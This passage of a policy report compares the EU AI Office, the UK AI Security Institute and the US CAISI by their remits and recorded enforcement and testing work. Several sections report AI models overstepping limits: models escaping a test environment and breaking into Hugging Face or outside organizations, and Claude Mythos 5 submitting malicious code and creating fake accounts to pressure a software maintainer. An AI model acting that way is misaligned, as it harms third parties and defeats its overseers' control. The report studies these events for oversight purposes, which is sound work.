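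The network then published NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document dated July and hosted by Singapore's institute. It begins with how to define an evaluation's purpose and select suitable tests. Shared guidance therefore reached "published" within eight months of the change in mandate. That is quick for ten governments, though governments can agree more easily on how to run a test than on what should happen when a model fails one.

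Shared guidance could have its most direct effect through a member that can compel companies to hand over their models. The European Commission, which represents the European Union in the network, is the only representative with such powers over providers of general-purpose AI in a market as large as the EU's.

### The powers of the EU AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Araujo and colleagues included it in their map because it evaluates models and works with the safety institutes, but noted that its mandate was much broader and stronger than the institutes' mandates. It enforces parts of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

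Its most important powers are over providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and are the basis for products such as chatbots and agents. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control. These duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year.

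All the main enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) matches each power to its article in the act.

| Power over providers of general-purpose models | Article | In force since | Publicly reported use by December 6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information | 91 | August 2, 2026 | Yes, from August 24 |
| Evaluate a model and demand access to it | 92 | August 2, 2026 | None |
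| Require a provider to reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 93 | August 2, 2026 | None |
| Fine a provider up to 3% of its global annual turnover | 101 | August 2, 2026 | None |

These functions are discretionary. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission "may" request information, which the provider "shall" then supply. The AI Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending a request.

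The office can demand access, unlike an institute that must negotiate for it. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since August 10, sets out the details. The Commission can ask for a model's source code and its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. It can also ask to inspect and change the system's internal state during a test. If confidentiality requires it, the Commission can tell the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the testers did. It may appoint outside experts after checking them for ties to the provider, including contracts from at least the previous twelve months.

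In 2026 EU legislators amended the act through a package called the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The delay does not directly affect the powers in Articles 91 to 93, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explained while the package was still under negotiation. A comparison for 2026 should therefore leave out the postponed rules.

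Missing national enforcement should not count against the AI Office, because some functions belong to other bodies. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a three-way split in enforcing the bans on harmful AI practices and the rules on labelling AI content. The AI Office covers systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions, and national authorities cover the rest. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single contact point, although the deadline had passed the previous August.

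### What the AI Office had used by late 2026

The office was active before it had any enforcement powers. From August 2025 it held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers about how they assess and reduce risks. The European Commission calls these dialogues its first tool of choice. It said that "in one important way, nothing changes in August" 2026, because the dialogues would continue. The dialogues resemble the base of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, where a regulator starts with persuasion. The meetings are private, so outsiders can tell that they took place but not what they achieved.

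The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, three weeks after its new powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, who runs a firm that represents AI providers, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. By September 1 the Commission had written to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). A spokesman said the questions were mostly about safety and copyright.

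The Commission then turned to two serious incidents. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic had reported that its models had gained access to three outside organizations during tests. In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information about the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

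By early December, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies, a spokesperson said (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expected it to open formal investigations in December or January.

On this record the AI Office had used one of its four main powers, so its coverage was 25%. Splitting Article 93 into orders to reduce a risk and orders to withdraw a model would lower that to 20%. Neither figure is much of a criticism after four months. If grounds for a fine arose once a year on average, the chance of none between August 2 and December 6 would be about 71%. A fine also takes time, because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply.

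"One in four" also understates the office's use of information requests. Within a month of the power taking effect, more than 30 companies had at least received questions with a deadline, and may have had to answer them. If the Commission relies on the replies when it decides whether to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, the function will have reached the top rung of the ladder, even though the replies remain confidential.

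There is less evidence of progress on the complaint system. The Commission has launched an online tool for complaints, another for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build on other firms' models. These show that it can receive reports, but to say more, a coder would need to know how many it received and what officials did with them.

Some critics think the office should have moved faster. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. In an open letter, three campaign groups and several researchers and politicians urged EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or the removal of models from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what companies report about themselves, and wanted the EU to check those reports.

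Staffing may be part of the explanation. The office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), citing the New York Times, put the AI safety unit at about 40 people. Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. An advocacy group that wants stricter enforcement is likely to ask for more staff, but a team of 40 would struggle to examine several advanced models in depth while reading replies from 30 companies.

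The law is unclear on whether the summer's breaches could lead to a fine. The act exempts research and generally exempts testing before a model's release. Both breaches happened during tests, which is why lawyers doubted that the act applied and why Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether it covers models that escape. Bloomberg's sources argued that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This view gets some support from another duty that can begin before release. The European Commission says providers have to notify it once they realize that a model in development will be among the most advanced. The duty to manage risks may not begin that early, though.

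If the exemption covers the breaches, the office has not issued a fine because it had no occasion to. If it doesn't, the office had two prominent occasions within weeks of gaining its powers, and a long delay would begin to suggest that the function is dormant. The coder should record the legal question as open and not choose between these readings until the Commission or a court answers it.

After opening an investigation, the Commission can still close it without a fine if it finds no grounds for one, and can reopen it if the company's information turns out to have been incomplete or misleading. It can also order temporary measures before opening an investigation, when the danger is urgent and there is initial evidence of a violation. A coder should therefore log and date the opening, any temporary order and the final decision separately.

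## The UK AI Security Institute: stated functions and recorded work

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has operated for three years, so its record is long enough to compare with its remit. The institute is part of a government department, and no statute sets its remit.

### From three functions to six

The institute's founding document of November 2023 gave it three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing foundational research on AI safety, and exchanging information with governments, companies and researchers.

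On February 14, 2025, the government replaced "Safety" in the institute's name with "Security". According to Rough's *AI safety* (2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, the government has interpreted AI safety as preventing and mitigating both accidental and deliberate harm. "Security" usually suggests deliberate harm, and when the government announced the new name, it emphasized cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime. It also gave the institute a new team to study criminal misuse and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

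The change was smaller than the new name implies. In a 2025 letter to Parliament about the institute, the science secretary, Peter Kyle, warned that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

The institute's current home page lists six functions, which mostly correspond to the original three.

| November 2023 | Current home page |
|---|---|
| Evaluate advanced AI systems | Evaluate risks to national security and public safety |
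| Do foundational safety research | Advance solutions such as safeguards, alignment and control |
| Exchange information | Work with AI developers; inform policymakers; share findings with allies |
| No separate function | Monitor the development of AI |

Alignment here means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, and control means preventing harm even if they don't.

The number of functions has doubled mainly because officials now describe information exchange in three parts. The AI Security Institute describes another function as working with developers "to ensure responsible development". A coder can look for agreements and meetings with developers, but ensuring responsible development belongs with the institute's aims.

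The home page may be out of date. It places the institute in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but by October 2026 a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade had apparently taken over responsibility for science. The institute has handled its older pages well, though. For example, Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year* still uses the old name, but a note at the top gives the date the name changed.

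### What the institute has done

The institute's longest record is in evaluations. In April 2024 it tested AI models already on the market, and it published the main results the next month, according to its *Fourth progress report*.

The institute has since tested models before their release. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that it was one of only a handful of organizations with early access to both Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's most capable models (transcript in Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites the department's annual report for 2025–26 as evidence that such tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. That figure would be more informative alongside the number of models tested and the share of vulnerabilities that developers fixed.

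There is better evidence that developers have acted on the results. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described changing their safeguards after the institute's testers found weaknesses in them. These accounts are more believable because companies have little reason to invent flaws in their own products.

The institute released Inspect, its free testing tool, in April 2024. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. In June 2026 the institute released more of the software behind its evaluations.

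The institute's main publication on monitoring is the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first issued in December 2025. In the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Jade Leung called it the most robust public evidence yet from a government body on the subject. Leung was the institute's chief technology officer, so this was not an independent assessment. A later study compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

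Some of the institute's research goes well beyond what "security" suggests, and a coder who relied on the new name would probably not expect it. The institute's researchers published in *Science* a large study of how AI models persuade people. In June 2026 they released a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked, in five languages and in both text and speech.

The institute also has agreements with other governments and with at least one developer, Google DeepMind. It announced a partnership with its US counterpart in April 2024, and agreements with Canada and Australia followed. The institute coordinated the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired.

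The table places the six functions on the ladder from "announced" to "used by someone in a decision".

| Function | Best evidence | Highest rung |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor AI development | *Frontier AI Trends Report* | Published |
| Evaluate risks | Developers' accounts of changing their safeguards | Used |
| Advance safeguards, alignment and control | Report on the future of AI oversight, May 2026 | Published |
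| Work with developers | Research agreement with Google DeepMind | Begun |
| Inform policymakers | Letter to the prime minister, November 2026 | Used, with some doubt |
| Share findings with allies | Reports on joint tests | Published |

The Institute has at least begun work on all six functions, so coverage is 100%. Coverage is 83% if the coder counts only functions with published work, and 33% if the work must have influenced a decision. By the same three measures, the Institute's coverage of the three functions listed in 2023 is 100%, 100% and 67%. The 67% is twice the corresponding 33% only because the 2023 list groups the same work under fewer headings.

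The institute's grants are harder to match to a stated function. In 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund of more than £15 million for outside researchers. The home page mentions working with the wider research community, but none of the six functions is about funding it. A coder could file the grants under "advancing solutions", because of the work they fund, or record them as unlisted activity.

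### Money and staff

Araujo and colleagues put the institute's funding at around £100 million in 2024. Bloomberg has since described it as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. The institute's home page mentions "substantial funding" but gives no amount.

The technical team has grown from just over 30 researchers in May 2024 to more than 100 people, over twice the reported size of the EU AI Office's safety unit. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) also referred to "over a hundred" technical experts. This figure could stay on a web page through years of further hiring, so it is a poor measure of recent growth.

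A breakdown of spending and staff by function would be more useful than either total. Without one, outsiders cannot calculate how closely the institute's spending matches its priorities, or tell whether 20 or 60 people evaluate models.

### Seventeen days without new models

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. Leading developers have let it test models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that giving it the power to compel them would take legislation.

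In September 2026 this arrangement partly broke down.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Earlier in September | Financial Times reports that Anthropic has withheld its latest model from the institute |
| September 22 | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5; OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| September 24 | Politico reports that the White House has asked both companies to withhold new models until US reviews are complete |
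| September 25 | A British official confirms the report to Bloomberg |
| October 11 | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed its decision |
| October 12 | The British government says evaluations of the latest models are under way |

Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A US official said the government wanted to secure American systems before developers shared the models with partners, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". This is hard to reconcile with the institute's early access to Mythos and Fable, unless the US government had reviewed those models first and still left time for British tests before release.

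The loss of access is usually given as 17 days, but that is the time between two newspaper reports. Nobody has published the dates on which the White House made and withdrew its request. The institute had also lost access to one model before the first report. By then, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, had asked about it in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model.

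Coders should also count by major release, not by day. Seventeen days is less than 5% of a year, but several important models came out around then. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had twice declined to submit a model within a month. It is less clear whether OpenAI had also held back its two September models. For each major release, coders should record whether the institute tested it beforehand, tested it later or never received it.

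Testing a model after its release can partly substitute for testing it beforehand. Once a model is on sale, the institute can test it much as any customer could, as it did in April 2024, but the developer can no longer fix flaws before the public gets the model. The institute could not test Mythos 5.1 even this way, because Anthropic had made it available only to a set of American organizations.

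The episode also shows that the institute can need consent from both a developer and the developer's government. A developer may be willing to cooperate but still hold back a model because its government objects. If each agreed nine times out of ten, independently, the institute would get 81% of the models it asks for. In September the US government's objection applied to two of the most important developers at once, so the risk was much more concentrated than in that calculation.

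Needing a company's consent to test its models can also limit what evaluators publish. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), a transcript of a parliamentary hearing, the Labour MP Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence. Byrne did not name the evaluator, but any evaluator that needs a company's permission for future tests has a reason to accept its redactions.

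The coder should record pre-release testing as blocked rather than dormant for the affected models, because the institute had the staff and apparently the will to do the tests. The case is much like that of the Federal Election Commission's advisory opinions when the commission had no quorum. Marking the whole institute as blocked would be misleading, since its study of open-weight models needed nobody's permission and it could carry on with research, software and advice. A longer loss of access would eventually weaken that work too, because the institute would have less to tell ministers if it could not examine the newest models.

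The reversal restored the earlier position but did not make it more secure. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported that developers could share models early without going against the administration, but sharing remained voluntary. Britain's announcement the next day said its evaluations followed "work with leading AI developers and the US Government", which suggests that officials had to negotiate to regain access.

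### Advice, emergencies and an accident

On November 29, 2026, the institute's directors warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also said current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

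Burnham read two passages to MPs the next day, then set out four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification and the use of AI for good. He said his intervention had come partly from the institute, and he also credited conversations with other leaders and with AI companies. Politicians seldom name the advice they relied on, so this is unusually direct evidence of the institute's influence. But the letter itself probably changed little. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency, and his principles could hardly have been drafted from scratch overnight.

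The letter falls under a listed activity, because informing policymakers is one of the six functions, but doing so in public was new. Until the end of September 2026, Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The institute therefore already had a way to advise the prime minister that left few public records. A coder who counted only published letters would have concluded that the advice began in November.

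MPs seem to have had more difficulty reaching the institute. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that a meeting with the institute, requested in July, was still unconfirmed after almost two months. One delayed meeting is weak evidence, but "informing policymakers" could include Parliament as well as ministers, so a coder should check both.

The government gave the institute two further tasks on October 12. One is to work with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for. None of the six functions covers emergency planning. The Cabinet Office press release *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says the work with the Centre is under way, so it has probably reached "begun", although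 there is no other evidence.

The other task is shaping a shared understanding of technical standards, in which Narayan, the AI minister, said the institute would take "a significant role". Based on the speech alone, this task counts as "announced". Narayan also compared the institute's work to the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He said earlier laws had achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them. The comparison is awkward because the factory inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's permission.

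A third kind of new work came from an accident. In July 2026, during one of the institute's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. The institute investigated and published its findings in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which reported that no harm had resulted. The institute also replayed the scenario and found that the model was no less likely to attack when told that the target was a real and unrelated person.

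The replays fit easily under evaluating risks, but examining whether the institute had set up its own test safely does not, because the test had run with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The institute had an obvious interest in the answer. Anthropic also published an assessment, but it had made the model. The institute's remit does not specify who should investigate when its own testing goes wrong.

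### Should the institute have legal powers?

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises the institute's "invaluable work" but lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. Among other gaps, the framework has no statutory powers to get access to models, no mandatory incident reporting, and no power to restrict or halt a release. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a company and the government disagree about whether a model is safe. Better access would not solve that problem, because a developer could still release a model that the institute had tested and found dangerous.

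Critics differ on who should hold such powers. The campaign group ControlAI wants to turn the institute itself into an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards, and says the government has already promised to make it a statutory body. These are separate changes, because a statute could give the institute a permanent remit without any power over companies. Such a statute would protect the institute from a minister who wanted to close it, but would not have helped when developers withheld their models.

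Parliament's human rights committee called in September for a new oversight body "with teeth" covering the whole AI supply chain, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* also says a new regulator for the most advanced AI may eventually be needed. It notes a debate about whether to wait, because the science and standards are immature, and suggests ministers could hold interim powers. Either approach could leave the AI Security Institute as a research body.

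There are good reasons not to make the institute a regulator. Companies may show a researcher a weakness that they would hide from someone who could fine them. A regulator also has to follow formal procedures and defend its decisions in court, which would take time that scientists now spend on tests. The institute has recruited well despite paying less than private companies, probably in part because it offers interesting research. The committee says the institute's work has depended on voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and wants to protect both.

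September's events weaken the first of these reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI came under pressure to withhold models even though the institute could not fine anyone, so staying out of regulation did not protect its access. But the EU's experience is a reason not to expect too much from legal powers. The AI Office has been able to demand access to models since August 2026, yet by early December it had not publicly reported using that power to evaluate one, while the British institute had tested several without any such power.

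One compromise would let a regulator or minister demand a model from a company and ask the institute to test it. The institute would keep its research role, and the company could not refuse just because cooperation had become inconvenient. But companies might then see the institute's researchers as informants for the regulator and tell them less. The size of this effect would probably depend on whether the institute had to pass on everything it learned.

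Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose another way to make the institute less dependent on developers, which is to have it support Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms that check whether AI systems are safe and work as promised. The institute could develop Inspect into an industry standard and help write the requirements for firms that test AI for critical national infrastructure. An existing accreditation body could then certify the firms. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that this would go beyond the institute's current remit and require a deliberate political decision.

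Some of this work could continue during another dispute over access, which is the proposal's main advantage. But the firms would still need access to the systems they check, so they would face part of the same problem. The proposal could also strain the institute's staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretch and say the institute should not become a research funder, though it has already begun funding research through grants.

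A British law would also be difficult to enforce because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond Britain's direct jurisdiction. Parliament could require companies to submit a model before selling it in Britain, but if the US government told a company to withhold the model, the company would have to disobey one government or keep the model out of the British market. It would probably obey the US government, and the institute would still have no model to test.

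## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation: stated functions and recorded work

UK AISI's American counterpart has had three names in three years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. It has always been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with no statute of its own and no power to compel companies. In June 2026 the government reportedly told it to stop publishing some of its results, so a coder has to be careful about treating a lack of published results as a lack of work.

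### How the remit changed

The institute's May 2024 strategic vision set three goals: advancing the science of AI safety, spreading good practice, and supporting the institutions and communities that work on AI safety.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, relaunched the institute and removed "safety" from its name. He asked the center to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security, and assess foreign AI systems, including checking them for hidden backdoors. IFP, a think tank that wants more funding for the center, describes the new mandate as more focused on national security risks and developments abroad. Lutnick also made the center the industry's main government contact for testing and research on the most advanced AI, according to a December 2025 NIST web page, *Express Interest in Working With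 CAISI*.

The White House's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. NIST counts seventeen tasks for the center in it, ranging from security research to voluntary standards. IFP notes that the plan is a "should" and not a "shall", so a coder should mark all seventeen as permissive. NIST (2026) told an advisory committee in March that the plan names NIST in more than 25 of its roughly 90 recommendations. Many of those are for other parts of NIST, so counting them all would credit the center with too many tasks.

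On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), the order told the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to create a "classified benchmarking process" for the hacking abilities of advanced models. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

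Lutnick had assigned the center only unclassified tests, so the order may not have reduced its formal remit. But the center probably lost standing. In March, NIST had called it the "central hub" for testing models within government, and it chaired a testing taskforce that included the NSA and CISA. Three months later, those two agencies had a testing role that the center did not have.

A separate order renamed the center by replacing "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. The center was using its new name by October.

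| Version | Functions added | Functions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic vision, May 2024 | Safety research; guidelines; cooperation; possible tests before release | – |
| Refounding, June 2025 | Assess foreign models and global competition; act as industry's main contact | None outright, but safety was no longer the stated purpose |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Check Chinese models for propaganda and censorship; help agencies run their own tests; work on data center security and incident response | None |
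| Executive order, June 2026 | None; classified cyber tests went to other agencies | None on paper |
| Renaming, autumn 2026 | None known | None known |

Part of the current remit may be secret. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had not released it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government, which then declined to hand over key documents. If the framework gives the center new functions, nobody outside government can compare them with its recorded work. A coder should therefore mark the list of functions as possibly incomplete from August 2026.

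### Twenty entries on a news page

NIST's news listing for the center had 21 entries in late November 2026. One only describes the 2025 refounding, and the other 20 form a small record of the center's activity. Where a date is given as a range of months, it is inferred from the entries on either side.

| Date | Entry | Function |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | First meeting of the international network of institutes | International cooperation |
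| December 2024 | Test of an unreleased model with UK AISI | US models |
| January 2025 | Second draft of guidelines on misuse | Guidelines |
| January 2025 | Tests of how easily attackers can hijack AI agents | Measurement research |
| September 2025 | Security work with leading American developers | US models |
| September 2025 | Evaluation of DeepSeek's models | Chinese models |
| Late 2025 | Account of the center's measurement science | Measurement research |
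| January 2026 | Request for information, apparently on securing agents | Guidelines |
| February 2026 | International network's key practices for testing | International cooperation |
| February–March 2026 | Initiative on AI agents | Guidelines |
| February–March 2026 | Report on statistics for model tests | Measurement research |
| February–March 2026 | Report on monitoring AI after its release | Measurement research |
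| February–March 2026 | Agreement to support tests of AI that agencies buy | Partnerships |
| February–April 2026 | Research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit | Partnerships |
| May 2026 | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chinese models |
| July 2026 | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Chinese models |
| July 2026 | Assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI | Chinese models |
| August–October 2026 | Assessment of GLM-5.3 | Chinese models |
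| October 2026 | Practices for handling AI incidents, with the NSA and CISA | Guidelines |
| November 2026 | Draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps its users | Guidelines |

Some choices are debatable. The Kimi K3 assessment was also international cooperation, but it counts only once here, as a test. The initiative on agents could count as a partnership. Grouping the entries by period gives these totals:

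| Function | November 2024 to May 2025 | June 2025 to early June 2026 | After the publication order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| US models | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Guidelines | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Measurement research | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Partnerships | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| International cooperation | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **4** | **11** | **5** |

The table alone can't show whether the center has become mainly an assessor of Chinese AI, because it relies on a news listing, which covers only what officials chose to announce and file under the right heading. The listing omits NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from November 2025, and, it seems, the draft guide in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, on which the center took comments until March 2026.

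The listing also leaves out private work, which could go on for a year without producing any news. NIST's March presentation describes agreements that give the center access to models before and after release. The companies waive their terms of service so that testers can try to break the safeguards, and the center shares its results with the companies in confidence. The taskforce that the center chairs passes findings to national security agencies.

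The government can remove even its own public record that an agreement exists. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed without explanation a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A coder could still learn of the Microsoft agreement from the company's own account of the partnership, *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*.

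Other organizations sometimes publish work the center helped produce. On October 28, Scale AI released DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale developed it under an agreement with the center, and the government chose chemistry as the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale tested about 30 advanced models with it and found that they usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous.

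The rest of NIST also shares some of the center's tasks. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a workshop in May, shows that the Action Plan assigns its task on incident response to NIST "including CAISI". One of the two speakers came from the center and the other from NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. The workshop drew more than 400 participants. NIST released a report on the workshop in November through its cybersecurity program (*Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026), but the report is not on the center's listing.

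### What stopped in June 2026

Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, reported on June 10 that the administration had told the center to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models. Hsiao cited people familiar with the matter, not a published order. On November 8, the Associated Press reported that the center "has stopped publishing its research" (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026)).

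Taken literally, the November claim is wrong, because by then the center had published three assessments of Chinese models and the incident guidance since the reported order. Later, the same story says more precisely that Congress began asking in August why the center no longer released reports on how safely "certain AI systems" were performing.

The later publications suggest that the restriction applied mainly to American models.

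| Kind of output | After the reported order |
|---|---|
| Reports on Chinese models | Continued: GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 |
| Guidelines | Continued: incident practices and the draft on measuring AI's help to users |
| Reports on American models | None on the listing |
| Results for American models inside reports on Chinese ones | Continued, with less detail in at least one case |
| Measurement research | None on the listing; no sign that the order covered it |

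The comparisons with American models are the most informative part of NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), released on July 17. CAISI judged the Chinese model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The four-month gap is at the bottom of the range UK AISI found when it compared open and closed models.

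The Kimi K3 assessment came out six days later. Its text does not name the strongest American models and gives most of their results as averages. Officials may have decided that they could safely name older models but not the latest ones. Alternatively, the American companies may have objected to being named beside scores that testers obtained by switching off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities.

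The listing alone is weak evidence that anything stopped. It has two entries about American models in the 19 months before the order, or one every nine and a half months. At that rate, the chance of no entries in the five and a half months from the order to late November is e^(−5.5/9.5), or about 56%. For measurement research, which had three entries in the previous year, the chance of a gap that long is about 25%. The case that the government stopped the reports therefore depends on the journalists' sources and on the questions from Congress.

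There was also little to stop, since the last entry for a pre-release test of a named American model dates from December 2024. The confidentiality terms in the center's agreements probably explain much of the gap since then. The center needs no such agreement to test a publicly available Chinese model, so it can publish its findings.

The order did not obviously contradict the remit either. Two of the Action Plan items that NIST quotes contain the word "publish". One is about Chinese models and qualifies the word with "as appropriate", and the other is about guidelines for federal agencies. Both kinds of output continued. The plan creates no specific legal duty to publish assessments of American models, so a court would have no such duty to enforce.

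Some secrecy has a reasonable security justification, because a detailed report on which model is best at attacking a particular kind of software could help criminals choose their tools. In his June letter, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, accepted the security concerns but asked the White House to let the center publish as much as possible, because outside researchers and developers build on its findings. The Kimi K3 assessment is roughly the compromise he wanted. It shows how far behind the Chinese model is but does not rank the American ones, which makes it much less useful to a hospital deciding which American model to buy.

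### The joint test of Kimi K3

The center and UK AISI tested an American model together before its release in December 2024. Their test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows that they could still work together quickly after the publication order. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model on July 16 and planned to let anyone download it by July 27. The center and UK AISI published their findings on July 23 in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

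One part of the test used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Models had to turn each flaw into a working attack, with credit for intermediate steps. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The other part was a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. But the network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended systems by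 itself if someone gave it a way in.

Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, so the overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability is less certain than the estimates for other models. UK AISI also lists this assessment among its own work. Neither institute specifies in its summary who ran which test, so this is another joint exercise to record only once.

### Testing without much influence

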